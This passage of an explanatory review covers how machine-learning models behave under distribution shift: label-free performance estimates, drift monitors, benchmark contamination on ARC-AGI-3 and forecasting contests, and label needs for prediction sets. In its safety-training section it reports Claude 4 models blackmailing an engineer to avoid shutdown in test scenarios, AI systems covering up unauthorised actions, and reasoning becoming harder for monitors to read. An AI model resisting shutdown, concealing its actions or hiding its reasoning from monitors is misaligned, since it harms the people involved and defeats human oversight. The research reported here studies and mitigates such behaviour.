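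Within those limits, the estimates are improving. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that when one outcome is rare, a model tends to be overconfident about the common outcome and underconfident about the rare one. A single correction can't fix both, so they adjust the confidence for each outcome separately, which also lets them estimate sensitivity and other measures besides accuracy. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real classification tasks. They mainly considered changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner.

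### Correcting predictions with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases and corrects them with a small labelled sample. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its patients have a certain illness. The model's predicted risks average 12% across 10,000 records. Specialists label 200 more records, chosen at random, and find that the illness is 3 points more common in them than the model predicted. The estimate is therefore

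12% + 3% = 15%

Each of the two averages has its own sampling error, and the 95% interval combines them:

margin = 1.96 · √(s₁²/N + s₂²/n)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the predictions on the N = 10,000 unlabelled records, and s₂ is the standard deviation of the difference between outcome and prediction on the n = 200 labelled ones. If s₁ is 0.20 and s₂ is 0.30, the margin is 4.2 points, so the interval runs from 10.8% to 19.2%. With the 200 labels alone, the margin would be 4.9 points. Using the predictions improves precision about as much as adding 80 labels would.

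Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so adding another 100,000 unlabelled records would barely narrow the interval. A model whose predictions were closer to the outcomes would narrow it by making s₂ smaller. The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate or that the shift is of a particular kind, but it does need the labelled records to be a random sample of the same patients. If doctors had tested only the patients they were worried about, the correction would be wrong.

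The same method can estimate a model's error rate. A second model predicts the right answers for the unlabelled cases, and the labelled cases are used to measure how far those predictions misstate the first model's errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a continuous monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The monitor raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the average error since launch exceeds the original error by more than a chosen amount. Its bounds allow for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit.

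One test added more and more noise to a stream of photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while a version that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and one that used no labels never did. The unlabelled images therefore gave a modest gain, in a test that allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delay. In a second test, on a small language model that answered questions, a better second model shortened the delay. The error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest second model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest.

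An average since launch is also slow to show a recent failure. If a model's error rate is 10% for three years and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another nine months to reach 12%. A hospital would do better to restart the average at regular intervals, though each new period would need its own allowance for false alarms.

Monitors that lack labels must rely on assumptions instead. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues replace the true errors with the predictions of a separate error estimator. Zhang and colleagues object that guarantees for such methods depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check.

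### What to do about an alarm

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, describes an alert that could have several causes. A website's records show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. An advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers could have caused the drop, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale could have changed how younger users behave, which may call for retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of a data table, which calls for a repair. A drift test can give the same result in all three cases. The survey also reports that such tests go off too often when nobody has specified what normal variation looks like, and engineers who get many false alarms may stop investigating them.

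Leest and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a data fault harms a model by reproducing the fault in old records that already have labels. If a failed link between two tables has removed some customers' ages, they remove ages from the old records at the same rate and measure how much worse the model does. They also reweight the old records to resemble current customers. They tested this on twelve weeks of records from a music streaming service, with five simulated faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. In week 6, customer profiles were missing for a substantial share of users, but restoring them would have helped very little. Fixing a smaller-looking fault in the payment data would have helped most. The size of a fault is therefore a poor guide to which one to repair first, although missing and late inputs were useful early warnings in the four clinical systems described earlier.

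The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults had caused the fall, and the change was apparently not visible in the inputs used for reweighting.

### Retraining on an alarm

A system could skip the investigation and retrain whenever the test detects drift. Subasri and colleagues simulated this on records from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that it worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, to allow for late labels. The method still needed labels for retraining, though not for detecting drift.

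The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports a gain of 0.44 in AUROC over an unchanged model. Since a perfect score is 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the groups of diagnoses reported. Retraining may well have helped, but the 0.44 figure is probably a misprint or measures something else. The researchers also tried many settings for the updates, apparently on the same 18 months of data, so a hospital choosing its settings in advance should expect a smaller gain. Because no doctor acted on the predictions, the simulation couldn't show what happens when a model learns from outcomes that its own alarms have changed.

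In the intensive care example, a model retrained on the hospital's records would learn that patients like those 100 have a 20% risk. Their scores might then fall below the threshold, so the alarm would stop sounding for them and the transfers that nurses had been preventing would return. Retraining on faulty data is risky too. If a failed table link records active customers as inactive, a model retrained on those records learns that inactivity means little, and it will be wrong again once someone repairs the link. Subasri and colleagues also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier while training on new data. They saw this with longer training periods.

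Even models designed to cope with drift can reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that a version of TabPFN built for drift was, on average, 1.4 points less accurate on shifted data than the ordinary version. Before switching to a retrained model, it is therefore safer to run it alongside the old one without using its predictions, and compare the two on a fresh random sample of labelled cases.

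## What is unfamiliar data for a general-purpose language model?

Nobody outside the company that built a general-purpose language model can say for certain which data is unfamiliar to it. The developers of a sepsis alarm know which hospitals their data came from, so they know that any other hospital is new to the model. A language model has learned from much of the public web, along with books, code and examples that the company bought or generated. Companies disclose little about this data, so a user can't look up whether it included a particular question or one very like it.

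Even a complete list of the training data would be of limited help in deciding whether an input is unfamiliar. Almost any long prompt is a new sequence of words, so it is out-of-distribution by exact wording, but its topic is rarely new. Users need to know whether the model was trained on cases similar enough for the same approach to work, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. What counts as unfamiliar also differs between users, since a law firm and a hospital may send the same model entirely different inputs.

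The kinds of shift described in the first section also apply to language models. If a country elects a new president after a model's training ends, the correct answer to "Who is the president?" changes, which is concept shift. A company's unusually worded contracts are a covariate shift if the law behind them is ordinary. Concept shift is often easier to repair in a language model than in an X-ray classifier, because the user can put the missing fact in the prompt.

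### Tests that stand in for the missing list

| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of known questions | How much the score depends on exact wording or numbers | The alteration may make a question harder |
| Private or newly written questions | Accuracy on questions the model can't have memorised | New questions may be of a familiar kind |
| Events after the training cut-off | Judgement about facts that no training data contained | The model may copy other people's forecasts |
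| The user's own documents and tools | Accuracy on the job itself | The result holds for one user, who must supply the correct answers |

A small drop on altered questions can mean a lot of memorisation. Suppose a model gets 90% of a published set of maths questions right, but only 78% after somebody changes the names and numbers. If the changes made nothing harder, and the model had memorised a share m of the originals and could solve 78% of the rest, then

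m + (1 − m) × 0.78 = 0.90

and m is about 55%. The drop is only 12 points, yet the model had memorised more than half the test.

Testing a model on new questions rules out memorised answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports on First Proof, a set of ten previously unseen problems on which the best AI model scored 6 in June 2026. With only ten problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Open conjectures are an even stricter test because no answer exists to leak. Models have since settled some, as in the geometry experiment described earlier.

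A company can still prepare a model for a private test without seeing it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this works for the foundation's older puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In these, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the worked answers, repeating this for millions of puzzles. The model has then practised on something close to each private puzzle.

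The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain integers, wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the colours the puzzles use, and the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles. But many of those are public, and the first set dates from 2019, so it doesn't show that Google trained on millions of imitations.

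### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols. They also compared new games with old ones, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve every game.

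| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models then available | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window. Neither set-up gives the model information about the games. At medium reasoning effort, the gap was even larger, with 38.6% for the standard set-up and 98.4% for the adapted one.

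Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the 99.9% to the set-up (the "harness"). That is right about the last 37 points, since the same model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's own set-up. But the harness can't explain the rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, unless ARC Prize's set-up also changed a great deal. The 99.9% is also a fair score for a customer who uses the model with the adapted harness.

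A test's set-up can badly distort how well a model appears to handle unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored poorly on the benchmark's puzzle games. Much of the low score came from lost memory. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its context tripled the score, and the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

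### Generalisation or wider training?

One can read the ARC-AGI-3 results as evidence of generalisation. The test games were private and deliberately unlike existing ones, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand and used them to plan. A model replaying memorised solutions would not need to do this. In the sceptical commentary *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance but calls its robustness the key unknown.

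The other possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model on similar games. Sample games have been public since the spring, and six months is long enough to generate many imitations and train on them. The private games would then be new examples of a familiar kind of game. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI did this.

The next change of format should help distinguish the two readings, because a model with a general skill should keep most of its score, unlike one that has practised a particular format. By that standard, progress on the older puzzles looks like the result of practice, because models that had improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-2 scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Some of that drop was probably due to the set-up, though, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. ARC-AGI-3 does not yet have a successor on which to test GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way.

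Researchers may get an answer sooner from open models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's annual contest scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that another team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so researchers can retrain them with and without the imitation puzzles and measure the difference.

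For a customer, the distinction matters most in work that few others do. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* described reasoning models as able to automate fields where they have enough background knowledge and where a program can check answers exactly. Companies can train models on almost unlimited coding tasks, but on very few that follow one insurer's claims procedure. When GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints of failures alongside the score. Neither the complaints nor a perfect score on the benchmark's private games gives an error rate for office work.

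### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests for bots, programs that use language models to research a question and state a probability. The events haven't happened yet, so no training data can contain the outcomes. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares the ten best bots, working as a team, with a team of ten professional forecasters:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
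|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability, so zero would be a tie. At −20, if the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, the bots gave it about 41%. At −0.26, the two probabilities are nearly identical.

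The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots. The improvement comes partly from better models and partly from better scaffolding, the program around the model that organises its research. Metaculus' *FutureEval* puts the value of good scaffolding at about nine months of model progress.

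Forecasting tests models on new facts more than on new kinds of task. A question about next month's interest rate, for example, resembles hundreds of earlier questions. Models can also get answers from other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that models had probably matched people with outstanding forecasting records. Some questions in that benchmark come from prediction markets, and the models see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with that price, and that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate records.

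Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells human forecasting, but a separate analysis supports its point about copying. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the benchmark's 527 forecasters with the market price they were given. At least 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The median of the human experts didn't beat it either. Parity between models and experts on market questions may therefore mean only that both stay close to the market price.

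### When the supplier changes the model

When a supplier replaces its model, prompts that worked with the old one may stop working, as some agent-building teams interviewed in 2025 found. A team writes a prompt by trial and error on one model's outputs, then writes software that reads those outputs. If the old model returned only a number and the new one puts a sentence before it, the software may extract the wrong thing. The upgrade is a covariate shift for every step after the model, even if customers ask the same questions.

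A rise in average accuracy can hide new failures. Suppose a company keeps 300 past cases with correct answers. The old model gets 276 right (92%) and the new one 282 (94%). The new model fixes 18 of the old model's errors but gets 12 cases wrong that the old one got right. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time, so the company can't conclude that the new model is better. But it can read the 12 new failures, and if they have a common cause, such as a changed date format, an extra line in the prompt may fix them all.

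The settings need the same check. A company that upgrades the model but still discards the model's reasoning between requests could lose as much performance as GPT-6 Astra did on the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up.

### Long tasks

An agent's actions determine which inputs it receives next. With five plausible actions at each step, a 20-step task has about 95 trillion possible action sequences, and no team can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

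Mistakes make unfamiliar situations more likely. Suppose a hypothetical agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% of steps afterwards, because its developers mostly trained and tested it on tasks that were going well. Over 100 steps it makes 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%. Over ten steps the difference is small, with an average of 0.14 mistakes compared with 0.10. This is one reason to have a person check in after a few steps, as most of the teams in the 2025 survey did.

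Some of the failures are worse than wrong answers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

### Safety training in new situations

Companies can write examples of good behaviour for only a small share of the situations a model will encounter, but the training has to work in the rest too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which it failed. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chat conversations without tools, whereas the test had them act as agents.

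The researchers concluded that the training had a gap, and that the models filled it with what they had learned about AI characters from pretraining text, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

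| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios much like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little, but showing it the reasons as well worked much better. In the smallest and most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools, yet the benefit carried over to agents. This depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that final rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better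 than with no further training.

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test also makes the test unreliable, much as leaked questions do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The experimental models are better evidence, and among them the one trained on advice did best overall in a broader automated audit.

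In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. The benefit of the documents also remained after later reinforcement learning. Anthropic had pretrained the models in these studies before it published the test scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included them. But the experiments used older and mostly mid-sized or small Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say that even a rate of zero on their tests would not guarantee good behavior in other situations.

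What a model learns from examples of good behaviour depends on what it has already learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about their intended values, then gave them identical safety training. The models could still learn different values. This is another case of underspecification, because the safety training examples fit more than one set of values.

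In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended values and behaviour, often generalises poorly. Lindsey also wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one Anthropic researcher's overall judgement, without a failure rate, but it is a useful check on the May 2026 results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which come from a handful of scenarios.

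In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in longer audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the search needs a benchmark to optimise, so it can't start on a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

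Companies therefore also try to catch bad behaviour as it happens, for example by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is now working on monitors that read a model's internal activations.

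## Do the research problems match what users need?

The research problems only partly match what users need. Research on domain generalisation usually rules out using data from the new site, though a hospital or bank often has some. Calibration scores average over all cases, while a user's decisions depend on the cases near a threshold. Tests of learning from few labels count the labels used for training but leave out those needed for tuning and checking. Researchers have reasons for these choices, and some users do face the conditions researchers assume.

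### Data from the new site

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue that real conditions vary too much for anyone to collect data on all of them, so a benchmark might withhold all information about the new domain. Their benchmark covers weather prediction, translation and the movement of vehicles around a self-driving car.

This is convincing for the car. Its training scenes were recorded in Moscow in dry weather, while the shifted test scenes include Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor, rain and snow. A company can record data in Ann Arbor before it launches there, but its cars will still meet situations that nobody recorded and have to react within seconds. A translation service has a similar problem because it can't predict new slang. The benchmark's translation models were trained mostly on news and parliamentary text, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations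 on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 30.1 on news to 21.5 on Reddit posts.

A hospital buying a sepsis alarm can choose the starting date and has years of its own records, which Epic's customers used to tune the model. Such a hospital needs to know how a special training method compares with an ordinary model adjusted with a few hundred local labels. Domain-generalisation benchmarks deliberately rule out adjusting a model with local labels. That rule fits the supplier's situation better, since the supplier can't adapt its product to every clinic before selling it.

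Even a supplier should be careful about relying on one benchmark. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models on several shifts. A model's ordinary test score predicted its accuracy under one shift better than its accuracy under a different shift did.

### Confidence near the threshold

Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose stated risk is above 9%. Of its 10,000 patients, 9,500 have a true risk of 1% and 500 have a true risk of 12%. It can choose between two hypothetical models:

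| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk when the true risk is 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Stated risk when the true risk is 12% | 6% | 30% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| High-risk patients treated | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 |

Model A has a third of Model B's calibration error, but it leads to the wrong decision for all 500 high-risk patients, about 60 of whom are ill. Although Model B overestimates these patients' risk, the hospital treats the right people when it uses that model.

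Researchers average performance across thresholds because they don't know who will use the model. Corso and colleagues used AUROC to measure the detection of unfamiliar inputs so that they wouldn't have to choose a threshold, which would depend on the application. They note that aviation can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while some areas of medicine accept far more because the alternative is also risky. An average makes sense for a weather service whose customers act at many different probabilities, but much less sense for a single alarm with one threshold.

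Checking confidence near the threshold is harder than computing an average. Among 200 randomly chosen patients, only about ten would belong to the high-risk group above. Roughly one of the ten would be ill whether their true risk was 6% or 12%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether Model A was wrong. It would do better to label mostly patients with predicted risks between, say, 3% and 15%, but it would then learn little about the ill patients to whom the model gives a risk of 1%.

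A second mismatch is that, according to Roschewitz and colleagues, researchers long tested new calibration methods mostly on data from the same distribution as the calibration cases. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) also tests its method on shifted data, and reports that results vary with the dataset and the kind of shift.

### What a few-label score leaves out

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested image models with 1, 5, 10 or 25 training examples per category. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so ten examples per category means 10,000 training labels, and the test set has another 50,000.

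Comparing methods that differ only slightly in accuracy requires a large test set. In one comparison, pretraining on 4 billion images instead of 300 million raised ten-example accuracy from 72.1% to 72.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points with 50,000 test images, but with 1,000 it would be about 1.4 points, which would obscure the 0.6-point difference. Researchers can also reuse the same test labels for years, so it is reasonable not to count them among the labels each new method needs.

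Leaving them out also doesn't harm a user who learns the true outcomes without having to label anything, such as a forecaster of tomorrow's temperature. But a hospital with ten labelled scans per diagnosis could use them all to train a model by the same method and have none left to test whether it worked.

### One supply of labels

If a hospital has 1,000 labelled local patient records and 3% of those patients have a particular illness, it has records for 30 ill patients. Splitting the records equally between training, calibration and testing puts about ten ill patients in each part.

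Ten ill patients is very few for any of these jobs. If the hospital uses the calibration part to build prediction sets with 90% coverage for ill patients, the cut-off is the highest of ten scores, and there is a 5% chance that long-run coverage for ill patients will be below 74%. If the model's true sensitivity is 0.6, the estimate from the test part has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so results from 0.3 to 0.9 would be unsurprising.

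| Ill patients in the test | Random records needed at 3% | Standard error of a sensitivity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 330 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 96 | 3,200 | 0.05 |

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the labels. The hospital trains on four fifths of the records and tests on the rest, then repeats this until it has done it five times, holding out a different fifth each time. Every record is therefore tested once, and all 30 ill patients contribute to the estimate. However, the estimate is for five slightly different models, not the one the hospital will install.

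A hospital that buys a finished model doesn't need to set aside labels for training. It should probably use most of its labels for testing, because without a test nobody can tell whether the labels used for calibration helped.

### Prediction sets that work for every outcome

Prediction sets that are reliable for every diagnosis, not just on average, need a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, and setting each cut-off requires labelled cases of that diagnosis. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the shift, labelled data from the old site and unlimited unlabelled data from the new site can't replace labels from the new site.

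Suppose two hospitals have identical collections of scans, some clear and some blurred, and the model gives pneumonia a low probability on every blurred scan. All the pneumonia patients at hospital A have clear scans, but half of those at hospital B have blurred scans that look like other patients' blurred scans. Without diagnoses, nothing distinguishes the two hospitals, so a system has to produce the same prediction sets at both. To cover 90% of the pneumonia patients at hospital B, it must include pneumonia in the prediction sets for at least 80% of the blurred scans, though none of those entries are needed at hospital A.

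So without local labels, no rule can be valid at both hospitals and as tight as possible at each. A rule that listed every diagnosis for every patient would be valid but useless.

The result doesn't apply if the hospital knows enough about the shift. Under pure label shift, for example, the old cut-offs for each diagnosis still work. But a hospital usually needs some local labels to know which kind of shift it has.

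With K possible outcomes and a tolerance of ε on each cut-off, the total number of local labels has to grow in proportion to

K · log K / ε²

The factor K appears because each outcome has its own cut-off. The logarithm appears because all the cut-offs have to be right at once, and each extra one adds another chance of error. Together, these factors mean that going from 10 outcomes to 100 multiplies the number of labels needed by 20. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by four, as with most estimates from samples.

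Han and colleagues proved that this growth is sufficient if the scores are reasonably well behaved near the cut-offs, and that methods that fix the number of labels per outcome in advance cannot avoid it. To prove the second part, they constructed a case in which outcomes come in pairs, and each pair has a hidden yes-or-no fact that determines its cut-offs. The chance of getting one pair wrong falls exponentially as labels accumulate. With K/2 pairs, each needs on the order of log K / ε² labels before all the answers are likely to be right.

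The formula gives only the rate at which the number of labels grows, but the procedure also has a minimum. For 90% coverage of every outcome, with 95% confidence that all the cut-offs are valid, a problem with 60 outcomes needs 74 labels for each, or 4,440 in total. With fewer, the procedure has to include some outcomes in every prediction set. For two outcomes, ill and well, the minimum is 42 labels each. The hospital with 30 ill patients would fall short even if it used all 1,000 records for calibration, and would need about 1,400 records. Ordinary conformal calibration needs only nine labels per outcome because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration samples.

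Han and colleagues also tested cut-offs taken only from old data, aiming for 90% coverage. In each cell, the first figure is for one shared cut-off and the second for a separate cut-off per class:

| Shift | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Clean to damaged photographs, 100 classes | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
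| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, new sensor, 5 classes | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

Separate cut-offs nearly solved the problem in the first row but made no difference in the last. It was not possible to predict either result from the cut-offs themselves.

Using a few local labels can be worse than using none. In a test with 60 human actions, ordinary cut-offs set from new labels covered the hardest tenth of the actions less well than the old cut-offs did, until there were about 2,500 new labels in total. Rare classes increase the number of labels needed. One simulation had 345 classes, each needing 91 labels for a usable cut-off, and drew 345 × 91 cases at random. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the classes on average still had too few labels.

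### Measuring the properties together

Several groups have scored the same models on many properties, looking for one method that improves them all. None has found one, though ensembles and pretrained models come closest. If such a method existed, the separate research problems would matter less to users.

*Shifts* scores accuracy and uncertainty together. Its measure adds up the error that remains as a person, assumed to be always right, takes over more and more of the model's most uncertain cases. A model can do well by making fewer errors or by giving its errors higher uncertainty. Ensembles generally beat single models, but the best uncertainty measure depended on what it was used for. When ensembles predicted rain and snow, disagreement between their members separated shifted data from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.66 for plain confidence. Plain confidence was slightly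 better at finding wrong predictions. Some weather is hard to predict even in a familiar climate, so a detector of unfamiliar data will miss those errors.

A joint score can also favour the less accurate model. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) tested networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. On scans from a new location, running a network five times with random parts switched off lowered its accuracy score from 48.4 to 44.7 but improved its joint score from 8.8 to 6.8 (lower is better). Whether a hospital should want that model depends on who reviews the uncertain areas, and real reviewers make mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test whether uncertainty estimates improve any decision. They also don't know how best to show a doctor the uncertainty of every point in a scan without distracting the doctor.

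*Plex* also tested learning from few labels, and covered ten types of task and 40 datasets. Larger models and more pretraining data improved most results. A model's error on its pretraining data predicted nearly all its later scores, with calibration the main exception. Reliability tended to be lower on data unlike the pretraining photographs, such as images of satellite views and cancer tissue. The users who most need help often have unusual data, so their models may be less reliable.

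Corso and colleagues scored five properties of more than 500 models for wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides. The properties were ordinary accuracy, robustness to shift, resistance to deliberate manipulation, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. For most pairs of properties, one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. A buyer who knows a model's accuracy therefore still has to measure its calibration.

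Ensembles improved every property except the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and raised the average score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning pretrained models raised it by about 0.08. Temperature scaling improved only calibration, and special training objectives such as IRM and group DRO had little effect on any property. Each gain is the difference between the best model from an approach and the best ordinary model, which favours approaches that the researchers tried many times. The average also weights all properties equally, which is arbitrary because few hospitals would trade a point of calibration for a point of resistance to manipulation.

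Later studies have found similar exceptions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image models on nine properties. Pretraining without labels and then fine-tuning the whole network improved most of these properties, but not calibration. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks trained on the same small photographs. One was better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, and the other at giving low confidence to its own mistakes.

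Li and colleagues propose using one score to detect unfamiliar inputs and another to detect probable mistakes, each with its own threshold. This clearly helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Part of the gain comes from their main measure, which uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds. A hospital would have to find both thresholds using its own labels.

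Of all these benchmarks, only *Plex* tests learning from few labels, and none makes training, tuning, calibration and testing share one supply.

### Should applications steer the research?

In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) argue that more research should start from a real task and its users' needs. Mapping land cover from satellites and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, and a standard benchmark would score both on accuracy. But a mapping agency also needs a method efficient enough to run over large areas, and an ecologist may need uncertainty estimates to put into a population model. Rolnick and colleagues add that a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, often works better on satellite data than the large vision models that researchers admire.

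In their account, the profession discourages this kind of work. Reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when they have little to do with the task. They call whole fields, such as agriculture, niche, and dismiss effective methods as too simple or assume that someone must have thought of them already. Collecting real data and gaining the trust of the people involved take time, so researchers have fewer publications to show hiring committees. Courses teach students to improve a score on a dataset that someone else prepared.

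This would help explain why the mismatches persist. Reviewers can easily compare methods on a benchmark with no target data and a single average score, while a study of one hospital's threshold looks narrow to them. But Rolnick and colleagues give no rejection rates or hiring figures, so their account rests largely on experience. They also mention some progress, including a conference track for datasets and benchmarks.

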